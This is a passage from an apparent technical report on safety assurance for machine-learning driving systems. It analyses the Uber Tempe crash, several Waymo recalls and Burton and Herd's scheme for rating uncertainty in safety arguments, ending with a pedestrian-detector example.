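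Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic, although a British closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle was broadly consistent with them.

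### Assigning the Tempe findings

The NTSB did not use Burton and Herd's three sources of uncertainty, so the assignments below are an interpretation.

| Finding | Most natural source | Why it is arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Environment | Uber knew that people did this |
| The classification kept changing | System | The classes, or the training data, may have suited a person pushing a bicycle badly |
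| The software dropped previous positions after each change | System | Programmers wrote this rule deliberately |
| The software delayed braking and then did not brake hard | System | Uber was managing a weakness it already knew about |
| The operator was not watching, and Uber rarely checked | Assurance | The operator could count as part of the system or its environment |

The missing goal is clearly a specification insufficiency, but it is hard to describe as a lack of knowledge. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although there were signs against crossing there. Somebody at Uber knew about the condition, but the software's design did not account for it. Burton and McDermid's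 attention to management explains this better than a scheme that covers only what the developers did not know.

The unstable classification looks like a performance insufficiency of the learned model. A shortage of training images of people pushing bicycles could have caused it, which would make it observation uncertainty, but the NTSB traced the classifier's outputs and not its training data. The choice of classes is another possible cause, because someone walking beside a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist. Uber's engineers had also decided that a change of label should count as a new object. If the system had kept treating it as the same object, this unstable classifier might have done much less harm.

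In terms of the safety contract, the operator's attention was one of the assumptions, *A*, so the contract guaranteed nothing once she looked at her phone. Uber could have checked that assumption on video, but seldom did.

Uber changed most of these things before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software can now give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, keeps an object's previous positions when its classification changes, and brakes without the delay, even if braking can only soften the impact. The Volvo's emergency braking stays on, two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber already knew the scenario, and it had changed so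 much at once that the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

### Closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It began offering rides on freeways in November 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and within months its cars were driving into roadworks.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or"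 failed to recognise the construction zone.

A failure to recognise cones is a performance insufficiency, which is part of system uncertainty. A wrong ranking of hazards is closer to a specification insufficiency, because someone has to decide what a car should do when it recognises a closed lane but staying out of it conflicts with avoiding something else. In an earlier recall over flooded roads, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The construction recall uses "and/or", so it does not show how much each insufficiency contributed.

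Roadworks are among the most foreseeable conditions on a freeway, and the closures in the Phoenix cases were planned in advance. The failed assumption was that cars would notice a closure and treat it as binding. Information about planned closures fits Burton and Herd's scheme less well, because their data category covers training and testing, whereas a car needs current closure information while it is driving.

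Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May and began updating its software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, changed their priority relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and give cars more remote help. It started returning to freeways on 25 June.

Closed-lane incidents continued after the remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department cited one car's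 attempt to pass police officers who were slowing traffic, and repeated incursions despite corrective actions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere and issued a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) dates the recall to 20 November, and Rivers reported at the end of the month that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. The June update may have covered too few kinds of closure, which would be environment uncertainty, or it may have handled familiar closures less reliably than Waymo's tests suggested, which would be system uncertainty. Either way, Waymo had weaker grounds for returning to freeways in June than it believed.

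### School buses and dark traffic lights, 2025

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving off too early after stopping for these buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why unusually clearly.

Waymo's cars had long had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

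Stopped school buses are foreseeable, and traffic law already covers them. The combination of an old rule with a new prediction method was less obvious. Waymo's engineers had apparently assumed that the rule against obstructing a bus would not override the rule to wait for it. The failure is a specification insufficiency if nobody had stated which rule takes priority, and system uncertainty if somebody had but the software did not comply. The release also weakened the existing safety argument, because test results for the earlier software no longer showed how the cars would behave. Testing the new software behind a stopped school bus for long enough might have revealed the problem, but Waymo does not describe its pre-release tests.

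Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises waiting for the bus over keeping out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

School officials in Austin, Texas, pointed to at least three more incidents after the update (The Washington Times, 2025), and NTSB investigators are examining events there, including one on 12 January 2026. These later events may have a different cause, since removing the one described in the recall does not show that there are no others.

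During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars interfered with one another. The cut affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, quotes the company as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed. Stalled cars added to the congestion, and some blocked one another.

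A single car at a traffic light that had lost power would probably have passed a test. The design failed because a power cut makes many cars request help at the same time, and the centre questions whether developers should treat each car as independent. A large power cut is rare but foreseeable, so this is mostly environment uncertainty, although Waymo's own fleet was part of the environment. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo afterwards began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts.

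### What case reports can establish

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that some path to harm does not exist. The Tempe crash refutes any claim that a supervisor made Uber's design safe regardless of how the software classified people. The NTSB's evidence is strong on this point because it had recordings of the software's output, the car's speed and the operator's gaze. The recall reports are weaker evidence about causes because the manufacturer writes them. In both the construction and the school-bus reports, the field for the cause is blank, and the explanation appears only in the defect description and the chronology.

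Case reports are weak evidence of how often a path leads to harm. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. If those trips were independent and alike, one such collision would be compatible with a true rate between about one in 9,000 trips and one in 2 million. Even that range is too precise, because Uber kept changing its software, human supervisors could step in, and people are interested in this route only because someone died on it.

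Waymo's construction recall has the opposite gap. It lists 13 events but not how many closures the cars handled correctly, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. The events are also not independent. Seven cars with the same software entered closed lanes in the same region on the same day, which may count statistically as closer to one failure than to seven. Citations are also biased, because they depend on someone seeing the car and reporting it.

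The Tempe report does not support the conclusion that rating confidence in the safety argument more carefully would have prevented these failures. Uber had no formal safety plan and no safety division, and it already knew about pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and operators using their phones. A low rating for the assumption that operators were attentive would have helped only if someone with the authority to stop the tests had acted on it.

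Waymo had people with that authority. Its safety committee restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026, and its safety board reviewed the evidence and ordered a recall, but the cars still entered closed lanes again that autumn. A lower rating for the June remedy might have kept them off freeways for longer, or the board might have accepted the rating and gone ahead anyway. To find out whether ratings prevent harm, researchers would have to compare projects that use them with similar projects that do not, including those where nothing went wrong.

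## A scheme for rating confidence by level and severity of uncertainty

If Waymo's safety board had rated its confidence in the June remedy as "low", that single grade for the whole argument would not have shown whether the members doubted the test results, the range of closures in the tests, or the step from "the cars pass these tests" to "the cars will stay out of closed lanes". It also would not have shown whether more testing could settle the matter.

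In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd propose a more detailed rating. They combine a safety engineering method for marking which steps in an argument need support, an economist's ranking of kinds of uncertainty, and a scale of severity from decision theory. They changed parts of these, and a few of the changes cause problems.

### Marking what needs support

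Writers of safety arguments have to show how the design deals with each hazard and why the tests and documents behind that account should be trusted. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) criticises doing both in one argument, because writers then tend to include anything that might have a bearing on safety. The argument becomes long and rambling, and reviewers overlook its weak points.

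Their remedy is to write two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and the confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Assurance claim points, drawn as small black rectangles on the arrows of the diagram, connect the two. Each one marks an assertion of one of these types:

- *Asserted context*: the background information suits the claim. For example, the list of hazards is the right one for this system and this use.
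- *Asserted solution*: the evidence is good enough to support the claim.
- *Asserted inference*: the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above them.

The Tempe crash illustrates why context should be considered separately, because no test of Uber's software could have shown whether the operator was watching the road.

Hawkins and colleagues want separate arguments for the trustworthiness and the appropriateness of context and evidence. If the evidence is a stress test, for instance, its trustworthiness depends partly on whether the technicians followed the procedure, and its appropriateness on whether this kind of test can support the claim at all. They consider trustworthiness easier to argue, which seems right, since a log can show that the testers used the correct version of the software but not that they chose a suitable test.

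An *assurance deficit* is any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a claim, because evidence against the claim might have been missed. At each claim point, the argument's author gives reasons to believe the assertion, shows that the search for deficits was adequate, and explains why the remaining ones are tolerable. For example, if nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, the author should consider how likely a check would be to find one. The deficit is tolerable if that is unlikely, or if finding one would barely weaken the rest of the argument.

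Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical insulin pump whose designers wrote the design document in an ordinary word processor, which could in principle have corrupted the text. In the confidence argument, this deficit is accepted because users have reported no such faults and tests of the finished pump would expose an error in the document.

The method is qualitative. Hawkins and colleagues argue that assessors must reason about the sources of doubt before they can put numbers on them. Their only evidence that the separation helps is "preliminary experience" of clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends the idea with operational claim points, which connect the design-time argument to a separate argument about operation.

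Burton and Herd adopt all three types of assertion, but they describe an asserted inference as concerning the argument's "deductive logic". The wording is odd, because a valid deductive step would need no rating, and Hawkins and colleagues introduced the category mainly for inductive steps.

### From Knight to Dow's four levels

The idea of ranking uncertainty by whether anyone can measure it goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A fire insurer can count how many houses burn down each year, but a manufacturer deciding whether to build a larger factory has no comparable set of past cases.

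Knight also noticed that people estimate how far to trust their own opinions and express the estimate as a fraction, which looks like a probability although nobody has counted anything. An engineer who is "90% confident" that a test set is complete is making the same kind of estimate.

Burton and Herd credit Knight with dividing decisions into those under certainty, risk and uncertainty, though Bradley and Drechsler, in *Types of uncertainty*, attribute the division to Luce and Raiffa (1957). Burton and Herd see the purpose of safety assurance as allowing decisions under risk where certainty is impossible, and avoiding decisions under uncertainty. In their version, people making a decision under uncertainty know the possible future states but not their probabilities. The three categories therefore don't cover a state that nobody has thought of, such as an encounter with an unforeseen scooter.

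Burton and Herd therefore need a finer ranking, which they take from the economist Sheila Dow. The table summarises their account of the first four levels of the hierarchy in Dow (2012), *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*.

| Level | What the doubt concerns | How to express it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random variation in the world | The variance of a random term |
| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports the claim | A probability or a confidence interval |
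| 3 | Whether the relevant evidence is complete | The weight of the evidence |
| 4 | Whether anyone knows the structure that produces the outcomes | At best, a subjective ranking |

The term *weight* comes from John Maynard Keynes, who used it to show how people can have grounds for a belief without a numerical probability, as Dow (2019) explains in *Risk and uncertainty*. Weight grows with the amount of relevant evidence, so another thousand daylight images add little to it if the car also drives at night. New evidence can even make a team less confident in its existing evidence by revealing a gap that nobody had noticed.

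The lower levels depend on the upper ones. Burton and Herd quote Dow's condition that a probability can be measured only when people know the full range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. A die meets this condition because it has six faces and a symmetrical shape. City traffic does not, so any probability a team calculates for it is provisional.

Dow's view of the fourth level is more radical than the scheme's. In *The Issue of Uncertainty in Economics*, Dow argues that an open system has no single "true" model for people to be uncertain about, because its institutions and behaviour keep evolving. In *Uncertainty*, Dow (2016) distinguishes *ambiguity*, where the missing information is knowable, from *fundamental uncertainty*, which nobody can eliminate even in principle. Burton and Herd say that only people with knowledge from outside the system can resolve the worst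 doubt at level 4, which makes it closer to ambiguity.

Ambiguity describes the electric scooters reasonably well, since people outside the project knew about them. It fits less well for pedestrians who learn to step out in front of automated cars, because nobody could have observed that behaviour before the cars arrived. In *The Issue of Uncertainty in Economics*, which is about monetary policy, Dow describes how people still act by using "provisional closures", treating parts of a changing world as fixed for the time being. An operational design domain does much the same for a car, provided someone keeps checking whether it still holds.

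### How severe the doubt is

A level identifies what a doubt is about. Burton and Herd describe how severe a doubt is with a scale from Bradley and Drechsler, who object to the common assumption that one probability can capture every kind of uncertainty.

Bradley and Drechsler illustrate the problem with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one third, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if the probability of black is below one third, and the second only if it is above one third. No single probability fits both choices, but both are understandable if people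 prefer bets whose odds they know.

One response is to represent a doubt by the set of all probabilities that the information allows, where a larger set means more severe uncertainty. The set contains one value for red and a range of values for black. Someone who knew nothing relevant would have to include every value from zero to one.

The next table compares the original definitions of the four classes with Burton and Herd's.

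| Severity | Bradley and Drechsler | Burton and Herd |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The person knows the value of the judgement | The person has full knowledge of the real-world system |
| Mild | Enough information for a precise judgement | The same, with a "probabilistically correct" judgement as an example |
| Severe | Enough information only for a partial or imprecise judgement | The same, with a note that the judgement may be subjective |
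| Ignorance | No relevant information | Not enough information for any judgement |

In Bradley and Drechsler's original scheme, certainty is about one judgement. A gambler can be certain that a die has a one-in-six chance of showing a four and still be mildly uncertain about the next throw. In Burton and Herd's version, certainty requires full knowledge of the system, which nobody will ever have of a car in traffic. This matters little, because they ask only for mild uncertainty. Their phrase "probabilistically correct" is a bigger problem. Bradley and Drechsler require a precise judgement, but the person making it need not be sure of the true probabilities, or even believe that there are any. An assessor may therefore have only mild uncertainty in Bradley and Drechsler's sense and still be wrong.

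Burton and Herd mention only the amount of information as a factor in severity, but Bradley and Drechsler's original definition also includes how coherent the information is and how skilled the person is at judging it. Under that definition, two assessors with different levels of skill could correctly report different severities for the same information.

### What the scheme leaves out

Bradley and Drechsler classify uncertainty by its severity and along two other dimensions. One is its nature, which is whether it concerns what is possible, what is the case or what is desirable. The other is whether it concerns the actual world or what would happen if things were different. Burton and Herd keep severity but replace the other two dimensions with Dow's levels.

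State space uncertainty, in which someone cannot list every possible state, fits reasonably well at level 4. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) include it among several similar ideas with different names, such as "unawareness" and "unforeseen contingencies" in economics.

The scheme has no level for ethical uncertainty, which concerns the value of the consequences. An assessor therefore has nowhere to record a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, and a reader could mistake a rating of "mild at all four levels" for agreement on that point.

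*Option uncertainty* is also missing. It arises when someone does not know what an action will lead to, even in a given state of the world. In Bradley and Drechsler's example, someone who takes an umbrella on a rainy day may still get wet if the umbrella has holes or the wind turns it inside out. They could add wind speed and the umbrella's condition to the description of the state, but would then have to judge the probabilities of many more states.

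They conclude that people can convert one kind of uncertainty into another, but only by making it more severe. Suppose a team adds "any other object" to its list of things the car may meet. The list now covers everything, so the rating at level 4 may look better. But the team does not know how often these other objects will appear or what the car should do about them. The uncertainty is now in a different part of the argument, where an assessor might miss it.

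### What counts as high confidence

Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at each of the four levels, so a single severe rating disqualifies it. For each item of context, item of evidence and inference, the assessor must be able to judge precisely the random variation, the strength of the support, the completeness of the evidence and the underlying structure.

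The reasoning behind this strict rule goes back to Knight. A decision under risk requires both a probability and good reasons to believe that it applies. Severe doubt at level 3 or 4 removes those reasons, even if the probability looks good.

The definition of mild uncertainty is hard to apply at level 4. It requires enough information for a precise judgement, but Burton and Herd say that reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible at that level. If a precise judgement has to be a number, no argument at level 4 can be rated mild.

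A more generous reading is that a judgement can be precise without being numerical. For example, engineers can state exactly which objects may enter the fenced robot cell, but not which may appear on a city street. The definition makes sense on this reading, but it limits high confidence to settings that people can describe almost completely. Burton and Herd appear to accept this limit, since they recommend simplifying the task and the environment, or collecting observations in service until the description has enough support.

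### One robustness score at four levels

In an invented example, a team assessing a camera model that reads traffic lights claims that at least 96% of the model's correct answers will stay the same under sensor noise. To test this, engineers take 10,000 images that the model classifies correctly, add random noise up to a fixed limit per pixel, and run the model again. It gives the same answer for 9,700 images, a robustness score of 97%.

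**Level 1.** The noise is random, so the score changes from run to run. The engineers repeat the test 20 times with fresh noise and find that the score typically varies by about 0.1 percentage points. They can describe this variation precisely, so the uncertainty is mild.

**Level 2.** The images are only a sample. If they are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 96.7% to 97.3%, safely above the target. The uncertainty is mild here too. (Strictly, a confidence interval is not a degree of belief, although Burton and Herd place both at this level. With so many images the difference is unimportant.)

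**Level 3.** The 10,000 images turn out to show only 200 different traffic lights, with 50 images of each. If results for the same light have a correlation of 0.5, the images provide about as much information as 390 independent ones. The interval then widens to 95.3–98.7%, which includes values below the target.

The engineers also took all their images in dry weather, whereas 10% of the situations in which the car reads a traffic light occur in rain. Without any results for rain, the team cannot rule out that the model keeps none of its correct answers there, or all of them. Even if the dry-weather score is exactly right, the overall score could lie anywhere between these limits:

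> 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 0% = 87.3%
>
> 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 100% = 97.3%

The team can give a range but not a precise figure, so the uncertainty is severe.

**Level 4.** The score is relevant to safety only if noise is an important reason the model misreads lights on the road. Some LED traffic lights flicker too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure can catch one while it is dark. If the team has never heard of this, the test contains no flicker and the score is still 97%. The team is ignorant of this cause of failure, and its general understanding of why the model fails is severely uncertain. Once somebody mentions flicker, it becomes a known gap in the evidence, which is a level 3 problem.

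The usual formula for the confidence interval shows why a narrow one cannot help with rain or flicker:

> *s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

Here *s* is the score and *n* is the number of images. The formula contains no term for conditions missing from the test or for causes of failure unrelated to noise. With a million independent images, the interval would shrink to between 96.97% and 97.03%, but the limits that allow for rain would stay at 87.3% and 97.3%.

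Burton divides the questions the same way in slides on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. Statistical confidence in a test result belongs to level 2, and the assumptions needed to extrapolate from that result belong to levels 3 and 4.

Even a mathematical proof would leave uncertainty at the upper levels. Verification tools can sometimes prove that no noise below a certain strength will change a model's answer for a particular image. This removes the sampling error for that image, but people still have to choose the images and how to represent the noise. Burton and Herd note that these choices increase the uncertainty at levels 3 and 4.

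### Two meanings of "level"

Burton and Herd use their scale inconsistently. They rate confidence in the evidence for a component that detects unfamiliar inputs as "limited to Dow levels 3 and 4", but in the accompanying discussion they write that levels 3 and 4 "will be harder to achieve" for the same evidence. The levels describe the remaining doubt in the first phrase, but in the second they are steps that the evidence has yet to reach. A manager who reads "level 3" in a report therefore cannot tell whether the evidence is fairly good or seriously incomplete.

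A simple fix is to use the level only for the kind of doubt and always state a severity with it. A rating would then read "severe at level 3" rather than "level 3", which is unclear on its own.

The boundary between level and severity is also unclear. Burton and Herd call severity "orthogonal" to level, so an assessor should be able to rate one without affecting the other. But they write that growing uncertainty at one level indicates a transition to the next. A test with only 20 images could count as severe uncertainty at level 2, because the confidence interval is very wide, or as a level 3 problem, because the evidence is incomplete.

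The scheme's measure for level 2 has a separate flaw. It sets uncertainty at 1 − *p*, where *p* is the degree of belief in the claim, so someone who is sure that the claim is false has a *p* of zero and is rated maximally uncertain. The measure shows how far a person is from accepting the claim, but an assessor would also want to know whether the reason is missing evidence or strong evidence against it.

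### Many ratings and no way to combine them

An argument with 20 assertions needs 80 ratings, one for each assertion at each level. The definition of high confidence separates arguments that pass from those that fail, but Burton and Herd give no rule for comparing two that fail, such as one with a single severe rating at level 4 and another with five severe ratings at level 3. They mention numerical methods for combining confidence but leave their use with the scheme to future research.

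The pass rule is also too strict in one respect. Hawkins and colleagues allow strength in one part of an argument to compensate for weakness in another. For example, tests of the finished insulin pump can make up for doubts about the design document. Under Burton and Herd's definition, severe doubt about the document would disqualify the whole argument, even if the tests made the document almost irrelevant. Their scale rates how severe a doubt is but not how much the conclusion depends on the part in doubt. Assessors could judge this as well, as Hawkins and colleagues already do in their confidence arguments.

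Doubts can also be connected, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether several lines of argument share the same deficit. If a noise test, a road test and a simulation all use the same incomplete list of weather conditions, three separate ratings of "mild" would make the argument look stronger than it is. For large arguments, they suggest concentrating on the assertions that contribute most to reducing risk, because examining every one may be impractical.

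### Doubt about the rating itself

A team that rates its level 4 uncertainty as mild judges that it has probably not overlooked anything important. It could be wrong for the same reason that it could have overlooked scooters. The team might then rate its confidence in that judgement, but somebody could doubt that second rating too. Williamson (2014) argues in *How Uncertain Do We Need to Be?* that levels of uncertainty escalate in this way however a forecaster expresses them. Burton and Herd acknowledge the problem, using Williamson's phrase "uncertainty escalator", and present Dow's levels as a way to give it some structure. They do not explain why four levels should be enough.

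In practice, a team can stop when another round of rating would not change its decision. It can also check its past ratings against events. If a developer's engineers have rated 50 assumptions as mildly uncertain at level 4, and experience in service later contradicts 10 of them, their next such rating deserves less trust. In theory the rounds of rating could still continue forever, but this check lets the team replace some of its introspection with a track record.

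Different assessors may also reach different ratings from the same evidence. Burton and Herd report no test of whether assessors agree, and their own work suggests that agreement will be difficult. In their article, they classify an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian as a weakness in an asserted solution. In the slides for *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, dated the day the article appeared, Burton places the same problem under asserted context. Both classifications are defensible and the severity is the same in each, but they could lead a team to look for different remedies.

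The people doing the rating may also want the system to pass. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) identifies confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice and expects a better process to help more than new notation. The levels offer some protection, because a team with an excellent confidence interval must still address levels 3 and 4, but the team can still understate the uncertainty there by rating it "mild".

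Researchers could measure the disagreement fairly easily by giving the same safety argument to several assessors, some from the development team and some from outside, and having each rate every assertion without conferring. If the assessors agreed about severity but not about levels, clearer definitions of the levels might be enough. If the developers consistently gave milder ratings than the outsiders, a company would do better to change who does the rating.

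## A pedestrian detector rated claim by claim

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd apply their scale to a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. They present a safety argument that could be used for any function built with supervised learning, and rate five of its assertions for this detector. Each rating is a line or two long and based on reasoning, since they did not test an actual detector. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on unfamiliar objects and faulty labels now provide some of the missing measurements.

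### The argument from G1 to G6

The top claim, G1, is that the detector fulfils its safety contract, meaning that its output meets the guarantees often enough when the assumptions hold. In Burton's slides for *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, one example of a guarantee is that the detector must find each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of *N* images, with a detection rate and a position accuracy high enough to avoid collisions. The team still has to work out *N*, the rate and the accuracy. The assumptions cover the environment, such as which kinds of pedestrian appear and how often, and the rest of the vehicle, such as the quality of the camera images. Hardware failures and ordinary software bugs need a separate argument.

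To support G1, the team argues that it has identified the causes of insufficiencies and has either reduced them or limited their effects. This argument has five branches.

| Branch | What the team claims | Typical evidence | Source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2, specification | It has defined the inputs well enough, its requirements are complete, and it knows the detector's limits | Standard vocabularies for road scenes, known triggering conditions, field observations, safety analyses | Environment |
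| G3, data | The data represent the inputs, and the labels are accurate | Data selection policy, coverage analysis, checks on balance | Observations |
| G4, design | The type of model suits the task, and safeguards limit the effect of its remaining errors | Benchmarks for similar tasks, tests of each safeguard, tests on the car's own hardware | Technical system |
| G5, evaluation | The trained model meets its requirements and has each safety-related property | Tests on selected data, mathematical verification | Technical system |
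| G6, operation | Technical measures and procedures deal with problems that emerge in service | Monitoring, recorded data, controlled updates | Environment and observations |

For some of these claims, evidence that strengthens one can weaken another. Synthetic images of street scenes help with the claim about labels, because the software that renders them has an exact record of where it placed every pedestrian. But they weaken the claim about representativeness, because they may not look like real streets or show situations in realistic proportions.

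The claim in G2 about the detector's limits helps the engineers who design the rest of the vehicle. If they know that the detector often misses distant people at night, they can make the car drive more slowly in the dark. They also need to know whether the limits measured in the laboratory still apply in the car. G4 includes tests on the final hardware because engineers may simplify a network or store its values less precisely to fit it on a smaller computer.

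A weakness in G2.1, the definition of the inputs, affects more claims than a weakness anywhere else in the argument. Without that definition, the team cannot show that its data cover the inputs, that its test images are a fair selection, or that it can recognise an input as unusual.

### How AMLAS covers the same ground

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, follows the order in which a team develops a component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. For each stage, the paper gives the activities, the resulting documents, and a template for that part of the safety argument. The first two stages roughly match G2, and the other four match G3 to G6 in order. The paper reports that another team has applied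 the method to an emergency braking system for pedestrians.

Paterson and colleagues object that argument structures such as Burton's give no guidance on linking the argument to development. The criticism is fair, because Burton and Herd name kinds of evidence but mostly don't say who should produce them or when. The AMLAS templates omit confidence arguments to keep the diagrams clear, although Paterson and colleagues accept that a team may need them. The two approaches therefore complement each other, and a team could use AMLAS to produce the evidence and Burton and Herd's scale to rate it.

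### The five ratings

The next table condenses Burton and Herd's five entries and separates the level of each doubt (what it is about) from its severity.

| Claim and assertion | Issue | Level | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2.1, evidence | Incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian | 4 | Severe, possibly ignorance | Detect all obstacles; restrict the environment; keep collecting observations in service |
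| G2.2, inference | The measured properties may not reflect the weaknesses that matter | 3 | Not stated | Safety analysis based on measured performance |
| G4.3, context | Hard to define which inputs are out of distribution | As for G2.1 | As for G2.1 | As for G2.1 |
| G4.3, evidence | Hard to tell how well out-of-distribution detection works | 3 and 4 | Not stated | Dedicated tests, including synthetic images |
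| G4.3, inference | Unclear how much such inputs add to the failure rate | Not stated | Severe | Safety analysis and targeted experiments |

Only the G2.1 entry has both a level and a severity, and the context entry for G4.3 reuses them. The severe ratings rule out high confidence in the argument, but the team would still need the missing severities to decide what to work on first.

### What counts as a pedestrian

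The evidence for G2.1 includes a standard vocabulary for describing road scenes. Such a description is qualitative, and nobody can calculate how complete it is. Burton and Herd therefore see a risk that the team is severely uncertain about relevant characteristics of pedestrians, or unaware of them.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used collection of driving images, which required them to define "pedestrian". For each marked object, they asked at least 11 people whether it was a real human and at least 11 what the person was doing. They counted only people who were standing, walking or running as pedestrians. Someone in a wheelchair would presumably have been classed as sitting and so excluded, though a car has to avoid them too.

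The answers also show that the number of missed pedestrians depends heavily on how borderline cases are counted. In a sample of 1,497 images, KITTI's original labels had missed 683 pedestrians if an object counted as a pedestrian at an estimated probability of 50%, but only 272 if the probability had to reach 80%. These numbers make part of the doubt measurable, but they don't cover kinds of pedestrian that the images do not contain, so the rating at level 4 would stay severe.

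Burton and Herd's first remedy is to change the task so that the detector has to find every obstacle, human or not. The team then no longer needs a complete definition of a pedestrian, because wheelchair users and scooter riders count as obstacles like any others.

The Tempe crash shows the limits of this idea, because Uber's software detected the woman in time but predicted her path wrongly. Detection gives an obstacle's current position, but the car usually needs some idea of what the obstacle is to predict where it will be in two seconds. Abrecht and colleagues expect that detectors trained without electric scooters would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. Even with the rider detected, planning software could still misjudge the rider's path if it predicts movement at walking pace. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) approaches unfamiliar objects by starting with the important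 information a detector needs to extract about them.

The team would also have to define an obstacle. A plastic bag or a cloud of steam may look solid to a camera, and a car that brakes for either will annoy its passengers and risk being hit from behind. The remedy shifts some of the uncertainty from defining a pedestrian to prediction and false alarms. It probably works best for emergency braking, where stopping for a large unidentified object is usually right.

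Restricting the environment is a more reliable remedy. In a depot closed to the public, where everyone walks and wears a high-visibility vest, a team could describe the pedestrians almost completely.

### From requirements to measurable properties

G2.2 concerns the step from safety requirements to measurable properties. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this step with a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

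They then express all of this as one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. Strength in one can offset weakness in another, so a detector might reach 0.90 and still report too many nonexistent signs. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the team has to show that meeting the threshold satisfies all the original requirements, an inference Burton and Herd have doubts about.

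They put the doubt at level 3 but don't give it a severity. "Severe" seems right for a pedestrian detector in a city, at least at first, because the team can name properties that matter but can't say how much of the risk those properties cover.

Burton and Herd's remedy is a safety analysis that starts from measured failures. Suppose a detector reaches its target rate, but most of its misses come in long runs when people in dark clothes walk past a dark wall. The team could add a limit on consecutive misses, collect more such images and test again. Each round makes the list of properties more complete, but the team adds only properties that an observed failure suggested.

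### Defining an unfamiliar input

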